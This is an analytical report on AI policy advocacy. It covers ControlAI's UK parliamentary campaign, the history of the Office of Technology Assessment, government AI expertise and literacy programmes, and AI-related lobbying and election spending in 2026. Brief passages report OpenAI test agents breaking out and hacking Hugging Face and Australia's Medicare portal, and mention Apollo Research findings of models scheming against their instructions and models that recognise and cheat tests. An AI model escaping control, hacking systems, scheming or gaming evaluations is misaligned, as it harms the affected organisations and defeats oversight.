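The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 how this can produce sudden change. If one of 100 legislators will sign regardless of what the others do, a second will sign once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on, then all 100 will sign, one after another. But if the second legislator waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first ever signs, even though opinion in the chamber is almost the same. On this theory, the first few supporters are worth a lot of effort, and a campaign can look like a failure shortly before it succeeds.

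García Martínez describes a similar pattern, with a hard start and faster growth after 40 to 50 supporters. The share who signed after a briefing rose, which fits her account, although practice at giving briefings would also raise it.

The totals only partly support the idea that the campaign kept accelerating. ControlAI had about 25 supporters by mid-May 2025 (one in three of just over 70 people). It passed 100 around December, a gain of roughly 11 a month, and had 125 on 5 May 2026, a gain of about five a month. These figures are rounded, but growth seems to have sped up in 2025 and then slowed. Staff may have turned from collecting signatures to drafting amendments, and the parliamentarians who were easiest to persuade may have already signed. In Granovetter's model, a campaign can also stall when even the most willing of those left would sign only if more people already had.

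### Comparing ControlAI with other campaigns

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* is the fullest assessment, and compares the campaign with eight others in Britain. Its two authors disclose at the top that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they invited criticism. They conclude that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of the campaigns, and that funding more of its outreach is probably among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk. The closest comparisons for speed are below.

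| Campaign and start date | Supporters | Time | Supporters a year | Full-time staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, 2024 | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| People's Pledge (for a referendum on EU membership), 2011 | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 |
| The Big Ask (for a climate law), 2005 | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 |
| Zero Hour (for a climate and nature bill), 2020 | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1 to 2 |

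ControlAI's result is impressive for a small group with an unfamiliar subject, but the ranking depends on how one counts. The 16-month period starts in December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first briefings to September, and counting from then lowers the rate to about 75 supporters a year. ControlAI's total also includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures and roughly 46 members of the Lords. It had signed up only about 46 MPs, or around 35 a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge. ControlAI gained about 31 supporters a year per staff member and Zero Hour between 22 and 45, so it is not clear which was more efficient.

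Efficiency in staff time is also a poor measure of cost. ControlAI employed 9 to 15 people in total, and those who worked on videos and email tools may have made the briefings easier. The comparison doesn't include budgets, so it can't support a claim about cost-effectiveness, let alone one about preventing extinction.

Another reason for caution is that a campaign can lose many of its supporters in parliament at an election. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but had 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI has supporters in several parties, which should protect it somewhat, but it has not yet been through a general election.

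### How much of the support did ControlAI cause?

ControlAI did not leave a comparison group of similar parliamentarians uncontacted, so we don't know how many would have come to worry about superintelligence from the news. Some of its supporters already knew about AI. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, as a supporter. In a January 2026 Lords debate, a peer who asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat said that a book had started his lifelong interest in the subject (Parallel Parliament, 2026). ControlAI may have given such people a reason to speak when they did without changing what they thought.

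Many signers may also never have had a briefing. According to the outside evaluation, there were more than 160 meetings, and 48.5 percent of the parliamentarians who were met then signed. Even if each of 160 meetings had been with a different parliamentarian who had not yet signed, that would account for only about 78 supporters. Most of the other 47 or so presumably signed by email or before their meeting had properly started, as the evaluation confirms some did. The theory of common knowledge predicts this, since it holds that people join because their colleagues have. But the same thing would happen if AI news were persuading parliamentarians and ControlAI were only collecting their names.

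Emails from constituents account for only a few of the signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and the evaluation attributes about 5 to 10 signatures to them, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

The evaluation argues that ControlAI must have been the main cause because parliamentarians have acknowledged extinction risk so strongly only in Britain. This is reasonable, and the timing fits. But 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence by mid-2026, and ControlAI had met only 18 members. Discussing the subject takes less commitment than signing a statement, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that legislators were taking an interest without ControlAI's help.

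ControlAI's staff acknowledge other influences. García Martínez mentions the spread of sexual deepfakes and the speed of AI development. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, later resigned with a warning about extinction. Miotti, who founded ControlAI, says Coxon's warning woke up legislators around the world.

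### From signatures to law

The campaign led to formal activity in Parliament. The Lords held two debates in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft the amendment, which its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law. The government later rejected the idea of a kill switch, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports.

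On 8 September Sobel introduced a separate bill that ControlAI had written to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill defines superintelligence as a system capable of seriously damaging the country's security. It would also let the government restrict the technologies that lead to superintelligence, and it would require Britain to seek an international ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that American politicians were proposing a ban at about the same time.

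More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, and the government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Their request is better evidence of support for a ban than the earlier signatures because they backed a particular bill, but they are only about one in twenty members of the two Houses. Private members' bills rarely become law without the government's help, and Mondaq expected this one to stall around its second reading, due on 13 November.

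Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported in September that the government was exploring narrower measures aimed at national security risks. In October the government added a clause on AI to the cyber security bill that Sobel had tried to amend. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. Smith objects that ministers introduced such broad powers at the last stage for amendments, with almost no time for scrutiny.

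This clause is the closest thing here to a new law, but ControlAI's part in it is uncertain. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the Hugging Face incident is widely seen as the reason the Lords added AI agents to the bill. The campaign may have helped by familiarizing parliamentarians with the idea that AI systems can escape control, and by showing that this bill could cover that risk. But the government might have responded to the incident in the same way without ControlAI. Much as with some earlier AI rules, officials extended a measure already under way while few people were paying attention.

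On 30 November Prime Minister Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was in danger of moving beyond human control and that he wanted the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester compact" on it in 2027 (Associated Press, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*). He cited the government's own AI Security Institute as his authority. ControlAI may have had some influence, since it had briefed the prime minister's office under his predecessor, but Burnham had less need of it because he had his own experts.

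ControlAI spent most of its time on backbenchers and peers, who can't introduce a government bill. The outside evaluation found about one meeting between ControlAI and a minister in the period it covered, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry. New groups struggle to get access to ministers, and enough backbenchers can embarrass a government into acting. The Big Ask campaign did this in 18 months, but it had support from far more MPs, and about 200,000 people wrote to them.

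In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), human rights groups also complained on 1 December that the government had still not acted on discrimination, privacy or people's right to a remedy when AI harms them. Neither a ban on superintelligence nor the new cyber security clause would do much to address these concerns.

### Research or advocacy?

Donors who want AI laws disagree about whether to fund more research or more advocates like García Martínez. She quotes a pseudonymous writer, Mass_Driver, who estimated in 2025 that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and who thinks advocates should outnumber researchers. In Mass_Driver's view, the main problem is that AI companies have bad incentives that only government can change, so another meeting with policymakers would help more than another paper.

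The best evidence for this side is how little some congressional offices knew. In December 2024 Mass_Driver met at least five that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Telling them this took no new research, and politicians with a handful of staff are unlikely to find such facts in a technical paper. García Martínez agrees that advocacy needs more money, though she doesn't put much weight on the ratio. She adds that parliamentarians' objections have forced her team to spend months thinking through policy problems.

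The ratio proves little by itself, since a field might need many researchers to give each advocate something accurate to say. García Martínez, for example, shows parliamentarians an experiment by the testing organisation Apollo Research in which AI models schemed against their instructions. She also cites the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that dozens of governments support. Without this research, she would have had little except the list of famous names.

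Research also helps decide what the law should require. California's governor vetoed one AI bill, then signed another after a group of experts had reported to him. The British government moved faster with its clause, and when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident that it would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. An advocate who wins a vote for a vague rule may find that nobody can enforce it and that legislators think they have dealt with the subject.

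Much of the dispute depends on whether donors already know which policy they want. Those who want a ban on superintelligence may need fairly little further research, apart from how to define and enforce it, and will mainly have to persuade governments. But if donors want companies to show that their models are safe, somebody still has to invent tests that a model can't recognise and cheat. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years will also put more weight on advocacy, because a research programme might finish too late, though a hurried law based on a mistake could stay in force long after the emergency has passed.

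The ratio that Mass_Driver complains about may also result more from American tax law, which discourages private foundations from lobbying, than from donors' beliefs.

### How a funder could measure the effect

A donor could pay ControlAI or a similar group to choose at random which offices it approaches first. This would be easiest in a parliament where the group has not started work. Andrea reports that ControlAI plans to work in every G7 country. In France, for example, it could invite a random half of the National Assembly's 577 members to briefings in the first six months and the other half afterwards.

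At six months the researchers would count how many members in each half, including those who turned the invitation down, had mentioned the danger in a debate, asked a minister about it or sponsored a bill. Suppose 3 percent of members would raise the subject without an invitation and 10 percent would with one. The study would need about 190 members in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and it would have almost 290. The donor could then work out the cost of each additional legislator who acted:

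Cost per additional legislator = cost of the briefings ÷ (legislators who acted after an invitation − number expected without one)

With the figures above, 10 percent of the 288 invited members is about 29, and 3 percent is about 9. If the briefings cost €200,000, that would be about €7,000 for each legislator who acted. Subtracting the roughly 9 who would have acted anyway leaves about 20, which raises the cost to about €10,000 each.

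If the theory of common knowledge is right, members who had briefings would influence those still waiting, and this comparison would understate the effect. A study across many legislatures could avoid this problem. ControlAI could choose American states at random and brief a tenth of legislators in some, almost half in others and none in the rest. If legislators who never had a briefing spoke up more often in the states where many colleagues had one, that would be good evidence that concern spreads. The study would also show whether a campaign starts to grow by itself once it has reached enough legislators.

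Interviewers could use a short questionnaire to test what legislators know about AI and ask them to estimate what share of their colleagues are worried about it. The interviewers should be independent and wait some weeks after the briefings, since legislators tend to be polite to people who have just briefed them.

Fellowships could use a lottery when several suitable offices want the same specialist. Researchers would then follow both the winning and losing offices, and read their bills without knowing which offices had a fellow. They should judge whether the bills would work in practice rather than count them, because a fellow who talks a legislator out of a bad AI bill has done something useful but lowers the count.

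## What have governments done to inform themselves and the public?

Donors pay for specialists to work in congressional offices partly because Congress closed its own office of technology experts in 1995. Several governments have since set up expert bodies for AI. Officials use their work, but there is rarely evidence that it changed a particular decision. Governments mostly offer citizens training in how to use AI, with a little about its risks.

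### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

In the 1960s Congress got much of its scientific advice from executive agencies, often from the officials who wanted money for a programme. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as its own source of advice. Technology assessment is expert study of a technology's likely effects, done for a legislature or government.

Most studies by the Office of Technology Assessment began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee. According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a report by the Congressional Research Service, the office's board and its director could also start one, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. The board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and the director, who had no vote.

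OTA's staff then put together a panel of experts and interested groups, including people who disagreed with one another, and hired contractors for much of the research. The report set out options for Congress without recommending any. OTA normally gave the report to Congress and the public at the same time, according to The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized*. In 23 years the office produced about 750 reports, background papers and other documents, and by the end it cost about $22 million a year.

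It took OTA years to earn the trust of both parties. *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how board members placed their own aides inside the office in its early years. By 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. The board later stopped choosing staff and panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of party disputes.

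Gibbons's caution also suited the office's position. Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, links experts' behavior to the structure of the institution they work for. OTA depended on many committees and on both parties, so it could have lost much of its support by pleasing only one of them.

### Did its reports change decisions?

Some of OTA's work entered political debate. In 1983 it reviewed the evidence on lie detectors for the chairman and another member of a House committee (Office of Technology Assessment, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing*, 1983). In 1987 New York's attorney general cited the review at a Senate hearing, saying that even the most narrowly focused tests wrongly labelled an average of 19 percent of truthful people as liars (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors on staff and job applicants in 1988.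 The review may have helped, but the American Medical Association had also spoken against the tests, and the attorney general was citing the review to support a position he already held.

OTA's most disputed paper, written by the physicist Ashton Carter as a consultant, was very critical of President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space. In 1984 the Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors". Gibbons had three analysts review it, and they advised him to keep it. The conservative Heritage Foundation used the episode to question OTA's balance in *Reassessing the Office of Technology*, and complained that the reviewers were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence. *The Scientist* mentions the dispute as a case where OTA's work had a clear effect, but the administration continued the programme.

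Cholesterol screening is the best candidate for a decision changed by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). In 1989 health organisations and many legislators wanted Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, to pay for the screening. OTA calculated that this would cost $5 billion and found no proof that it would make older people healthier. Congress rejected the proposal. An assistant director of OTA credited the office with the saving, but Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute objected that many others shared OTA's opinion, so Congress might have refused anyway.

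Even a small influence could have been worth the money, however. If OTA's analysis raised the chance of a refusal by just one percentage point, and the screening really was useless, the expected saving was:

0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million

That would have paid for the whole office for more than two years. The same reasoning would apply to an AI law that imposes large costs or prevents large harms, although nobody can reliably estimate most of the harms.

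*The Scientist* says OTA's effects were usually more subtle and indirect. This is plausible. *Guiding State AI Policy with Actionable Data-Driven Insights* notes that policymakers more often take ideas and general understanding from research than apply it directly to a decision. But the claim is hard to test, because an office with no influence could also describe its influence as subtle, and no experiment gave OTA's reports to some randomly chosen committees and not others.

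### Why Congress closed it, and what came next

Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 and promised a smaller government. Representative Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee on Congress's own budget, called the staff of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) "good, solid professionals" but argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that the GAO was made up of "auditors and accountants, not scientists". A compromise to move most of OTA's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service failed, and the closure ended all 200 jobs, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995).

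OTA had made enemies over missile defence, but it also had too few supporters. The Federation of American Scientists' essay blames a lack of demand, since few members of Congress ever used the office. A Senate aide said at the time that most members would "just stare blankly" if asked what OTA had accomplished. A columnist in the Los Angeles Times (1989) had already called its work "the triumph of analysis over usefulness". Those in Congress who did use the office complained that it was slow. A report could take 18 months or more, and a former chairman of the House science committee said many arrived well after the decision had been made.

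Congress later gave part of the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) work to what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 2002 the GAO published a trial assessment of fingerprint scanning and similar technologies for border control. By 2019 it had produced 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged over 30 publications a year, but many were short papers, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The GAO opened a larger science and technology office in 2019 with 49 staff, and Transformer reports that it now has more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing", though not a full replacement.

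The new office is a small addition to a workforce that has shrunk. *Written Testimony of Dr. Beth Simone Noveck*, given to a House subcommittee, reports that congressional committees have about 40 percent fewer staff than in 1980. Congress's three main research and budget agencies have lost 45 percent of their expertise since the mid-1970s. Congress also has to write more precise laws than before, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of vague laws.

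Senators' staff can't easily learn about the latest AI by trying it. Their offices have chatbots but aren't allowed to use the more advanced tools that Congress is debating, according to *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026). There may be good security reasons for this, but an aide who has only used a chatbot to summarise letters will find it harder to imagine what an AI agent could do on its own.

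### Newer sources of expertise

Germany's parliament has had its own technology assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it, which keeps the analysts at some distance from the politicians. According to Transformer, the office produced a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched, so parliamentary experts can work faster than OTA often did. The study is hard to trace to any law, though, because the EU was already negotiating the AI Act by then and the German parliament had little to decide alone.

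Britain's AI Security Institute does its own research. It began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million, and it tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. The government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so it could compete for specialists. The institute can't stop a company from releasing a model, but there is good evidence that its tests have changed what companies do. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute's reports had led it to fix weaknesses in its safeguards.

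The institute's influence on law is less certain. Prime Minister Burnham cited the institute in his November 2026 warning about AI. Ministers can also consult it when they draft rules such as the AI clause in the cyber security bill. But the Hugging Face incident probably did more to prompt that clause than any of the institute's tests.

The *International AI Safety Report* is written for many governments. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads about 100 experts who review the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work. Like OTA's reports, it doesn't recommend policies. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The United States supported the first edition but not the second.

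An annual report on AI is hard to keep current. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in late 2025 because too much had changed since the first edition, and the 2026 edition came out months before OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare portal and Hugging Face. There is little evidence that the report has changed a government's decision. Two weeks after the first edition, governments met at a summit in Paris, where they talked more about investment than about safety and agreed no binding rules. The report's main effect may be to give campaigners such as García Martínez more authority.

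Short primers cost much less. Researchers at Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, wrote an eight-page primer for California legislators and presented it to them in Sacramento (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *LLNL, CFCE and Livermore Lab Foundation release AI primer for state lawmakers*). It covers how AI works, its potential economic benefits, and risks such as bias, misinformation, system failures and poor security, and it takes no position on any bill. A private foundation paid for it, with support from a non-profit affiliated with the state's Chamber of Commerce. The laboratory's announcement contains no evidence that any legislator has used it.

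A written guide may also be the wrong format. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) surveyed 35 people in small Pennsylvania local governments, mostly senior staff. Half said a lack of staff expertise was the biggest barrier to using AI responsibly, ahead of money at 38 percent. They wanted basic training and a chance to see what neighbouring governments were doing, and were much less interested in a formal report. The sample is tiny, and the survey was about their own use of AI, not laws for companies. Still, the finding matches the experiments on veterans' bills, in which an aide explained a one-page handout in person.

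California's expert group on frontier AI, whose recommendations Senator Wiener drew on for SB 53, has the strongest claim to have shaped a law. Its advantages over most of OTA's panels were that the governor who would decide on the bill had asked for its advice and that the advice arrived in time.

### What governments teach citizens

The EU has made AI literacy a legal duty, though mostly for employers. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act has required companies and public bodies that develop or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that their staff have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications must therefore try to make sure its loan officers know how the system can go wrong, but Article 4 doesn't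 require it to teach its customers anything. The Act sets no specific fine for breaking this rule.

Companies complained that the AI literacy duty was vague. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing it and having the Commission and national governments encourage AI literacy instead. The EU's data protection authorities objected that this would weaken the AI Act, and legislators then negotiated over how much of the duty companies should keep. Encouragement might reach more people than a rule for employers, but only if governments fund it. Without the duty, nobody could hold a company responsible for leaving its staff untrained.

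U.S. Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, introduced the Consumers LEARN AI Act in July 2024. The bill would have the Secretary of Commerce write a national strategy for AI literacy and run a public campaign in several languages. According to *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026), people would learn what AI can and can't do, where they encounter it in daily life, how to protect their data and how to avoid deception, with examples from personal finance and health care.

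Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Kelly on AI, supports the idea with the example of lawyers who trusted a chatbot and cited court cases that did not exist. A database of legal decisions involving such errors had 891 entries by early 2026. The bill did not pass in 2024. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, combined with another AI education bill, and it had not become law by the time of Wagstaff's talk in February 2026. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, they will have to introduce it again.

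Other governments have gone ahead without a special law, and most of them concentrate on using AI.

| Programme | Audience | Main content | Risks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (2025) | Staff who work with AI systems | Informed use | Harms from the employer's own systems |
| Consumers LEARN AI Act (proposed) | US consumers | Everyday use | Errors, loss of privacy, deception |
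| Estonia's AI Leap (2025) | Older school students and their teachers | Learning with AI tools | Relying on AI too much |
| US executive order on AI education (2025) | School students and teachers | Skills for an AI economy | Few |
| UK workplace training (expanded in 2026) | 10 million workers by 2030 | Basic skills for work | Careless use |

These programmes teach people to use AI, and mostly cover risks that users can reduce by being careful. A worker could complete any of them without hearing about loss of control or extinction, or about what governments could require of frontier AI companies. Teaching people to use AI still overlaps with warning them about it, because someone who learns that a chatbot invents facts has learned something about the technology's limits, and may be less surprised to hear that developers can't fully control their models.

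Governments have reasons to prefer teaching AI skills. Such teaching may raise productivity, few voters object to it, and technology companies are willing to supply the courses, as Google and Microsoft have in Britain. A government that told people AI might escape human control would have to explain why it let companies keep building it. But agencies do warn the public about particular dangers. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, has told consumers that scammers can use AI to imitate a relative's voice.

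The people who run these programmes usually count participants. Noveck told Congress that InnovateUS, the non-profit she founded, had trained more than 125,000 public servants in AI and other skills in a year, in partnership with over 40 states and cities. That is far more people than any privately funded fellowship trains. But the figure doesn't measure what participants learned, and most of them will never write an AI law.

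### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group of people hears from experts, discusses an issue for several days and makes recommendations. Taking part could give members a much deeper understanding than a poster or an online course would, and they have to consider risks and rules as well as how to use the technology. But very few people take part, so the rest of the public learns from an assembly only if journalists and politicians pay attention to it.

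Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, when it held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council. Sixty randomly selected residents discussed AI over three weekends and then advised the government. Negotiators had agreed the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the panel met too late to influence it. National governments have rarely held such panels since, and in 2025 and 2026 they put far more effort into skills training.

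Noveck criticizes exercises that invite people to talk without letting them affect a decision. Her example is Madrid, where residents submitted more than 28,000 proposals on a city website in seven years and the city enacted one. Brazil's Senate has done better by asking the public for something it can use right away. In 2024 people sent in 69,000 questions for witnesses at 440 hearings, and senators responded to about 90 percent of them. A legislature could do the same for a hearing on frontier AI, which would at least show members what the public wants to know.

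### Should governments rebuild their own expertise?

The argument for doing so is that legislators will get their information from someone, and companies currently have the most to offer. *I Want My OTA* (2026), also for the Federation of American Scientists, describes a draft bill that AI company lobbyists have been showing members of Congress. One provision would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Legislators need someone to tell them that "imminent" may exclude most of the dangers people worry about, since testers can rarely say when a model will cause harm, and a company's lobbyist has little reason to do so.

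Legislators say they want such help. Representative Sam Liccardo has said that Congress must "dramatically increase" its basic knowledge to legislate meaningfully. Wagstaff counted about 90 openings in Congress for the 36 fellows in one science programme. Tudor (2026), in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, argues that Congress should consider reviving the Office of Technology Assessment. On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican introduced a bill to revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology.

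The bill's sponsors have tried to fix the original office's problems. Any member of Congress could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to answer within 14 days, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*. The board would still approve major studies and would try to balance them between the two parties' requests. The director would publish the number of requests from each party every year. These rules should give more members a reason to defend the office.

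OTA was slow partly because its experts argued with one another and reviewed each other's work, which also made its reports hard to dismiss. An analyst with 14 days can explain a clause of a bill or summarise existing research, but can't run new tests or bring together experts who disagree. For AI, quick answers may still be more useful, because a thorough study might describe models that companies have already replaced.

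Money is a more serious problem. The bill names no sum, and the latest request is for $6 million, according to FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*. Thirty-four members of the House asked for that amount in 2025, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. In real terms, it is less than the $2 million OTA received in 1974, its first year, which is equivalent to $8.6 million in 2019 prices. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year, which would still be a tiny share of federal spending. With $6 million, an office could hardly hire many people whom AI companies also want.

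Critics of a revival can also propose the smaller step of strengthening the existing agencies and adding a science adviser's office, as a review that Congress ordered in 2018 recommended. According to AIP, staff told the reviewers that they wanted a standing list of experts to call. Such a list would cost very little. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) is a draft bill to create the adviser's office. The office would avoid some of the duplication that Packard complained about, but if the adviser mainly referred members to experts employed elsewhere, the advice would depend on who employed them.

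People on both sides worry about political control. Conservatives suspected the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) of presenting liberal opinions as science, while the policy scholar Richard Sclove objected that OTA's neutral tone hid the value judgments in every study. Somebody has to decide, for instance, whether a study of AI in hiring should cover discrimination or only efficiency. A new office could treat both parties' requests equally and still ignore a danger that neither asked about.

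The executive branch can change the message more directly, by changing the name or remit of a government AI institute. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They may have been right to concentrate a small staff on the most serious dangers, but people concerned about biased software lost a public source of evidence. Four months later, the US administration removed "safety" from its own institute's name and added "innovation".

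These governments also want AI companies to invest. The British department that renamed the institute was also responsible for promoting AI, and it announced a partnership with Anthropic the same day. Ministers who have promised growth from AI have a reason to emphasise dangers that technical fixes can handle over those that would require them to stop a project. This doesn't mean that the institute's tests are biased, and companies might refuse to share their models with a hostile agency.

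An office that works for a legislature is less exposed to this conflict because it doesn't run industrial policy, but it still depends on the majority for its budget. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen OTA by funding it. In 2019 the House approved $6 million, but the final budget left it out.

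## Does it matter who pays for the information?

Most of the people who explain AI to legislators and voters work for somebody with a stake in what those audiences conclude. That is a good reason to check their claims, but not a strong one for rejecting them. Funders probably influence which subjects get studied and which speakers get heard more than they influence what any one speaker says. There is little evidence that the large sums they spent on the 2026 US elections changed many votes.

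### Lobbyists and super PACs

The biggest technology companies spend more on lobbying than companies that specialize in AI. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter (UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*), and Meta spent $5.9 million in Washington from July to September 2026 (Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). In the same three months, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, both company records (Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*, 2026). Anthropic had already nearly tripled its spending in the first half of the year, and OpenAI had nearly doubled its spending (Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*).

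These sums cover every subject the companies lobby on. Anthropic's filing included children's safety online, chip exports and who should pay for the electricity data centres use. OpenAI's included copyright, cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. An official who meets these lobbyists may learn a lot about AI, but mostly about the parts that affect a pending bill.

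The companies' founders and investors also pay for election campaigns. The super PAC network Leading the Future began in August 2025 and supports light regulation under a single national law that overrides state laws. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave the network $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. The network said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

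Public First Action, on the other side, is a non-profit that wants stronger safeguards and works with super PACs that support candidates from both parties. Anthropic has given it $40 million in two equal donations. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026), the company says the group may spend the money only on public education and policy work, not on getting anyone elected.

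That restriction may matter less than it appears to. Suppose a group has $40 million from other donors and plans to split it evenly between education and elections. If a company then gives it $40 million for education only, the group can move all the other donors' money to elections. The gift complies with the restriction, but election spending still rises by $20 million. Nobody outside Public First Action can tell whether this happened. The group said in June that it had raised $80 million, when Anthropic had given only the first $20 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), so about $60 million came from other sources. As a non-profit, the group does not have to name them.

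Super PACs that favour stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million on the elections and those that favour lighter rules spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which used federal filings up to 6 November, before the final reports were due. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October. People who want AI regulation often assume that the industry outspends them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation, which these figures contradict.

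The totals vary because people count different things. Leading the Future had paid out $52 million by 14 October, but Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* notes that $47 million of this went to other committees, so adding the transfers to those committees' spending would count the same money twice. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic's money in the more than $180 million that AI companies and their leaders gave to political groups, which it describes as part of an effort to drown out the public, whereas Curi describes Anthropic's allies as a check on the industry. Whether the industry dominated the election therefore depends partly on whether a company that asks for regulation counts as part of the industry.

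### What the midterms showed

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and every AI group had some results to celebrate. The first two rows below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the third comes from Gage.

| Group | Aim | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national rules | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won, with two races still undecided |
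| Public First | Stricter rules | $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Defeat of candidates they linked to the AI industry | Not given separately | All 11 targets lost |

Leading the Future has the better record of the two large networks, but it put much of its money into safe seats. All three candidates it backed in competitive general-election races lost, by Gage's count. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in competitive races backed candidates who lost.

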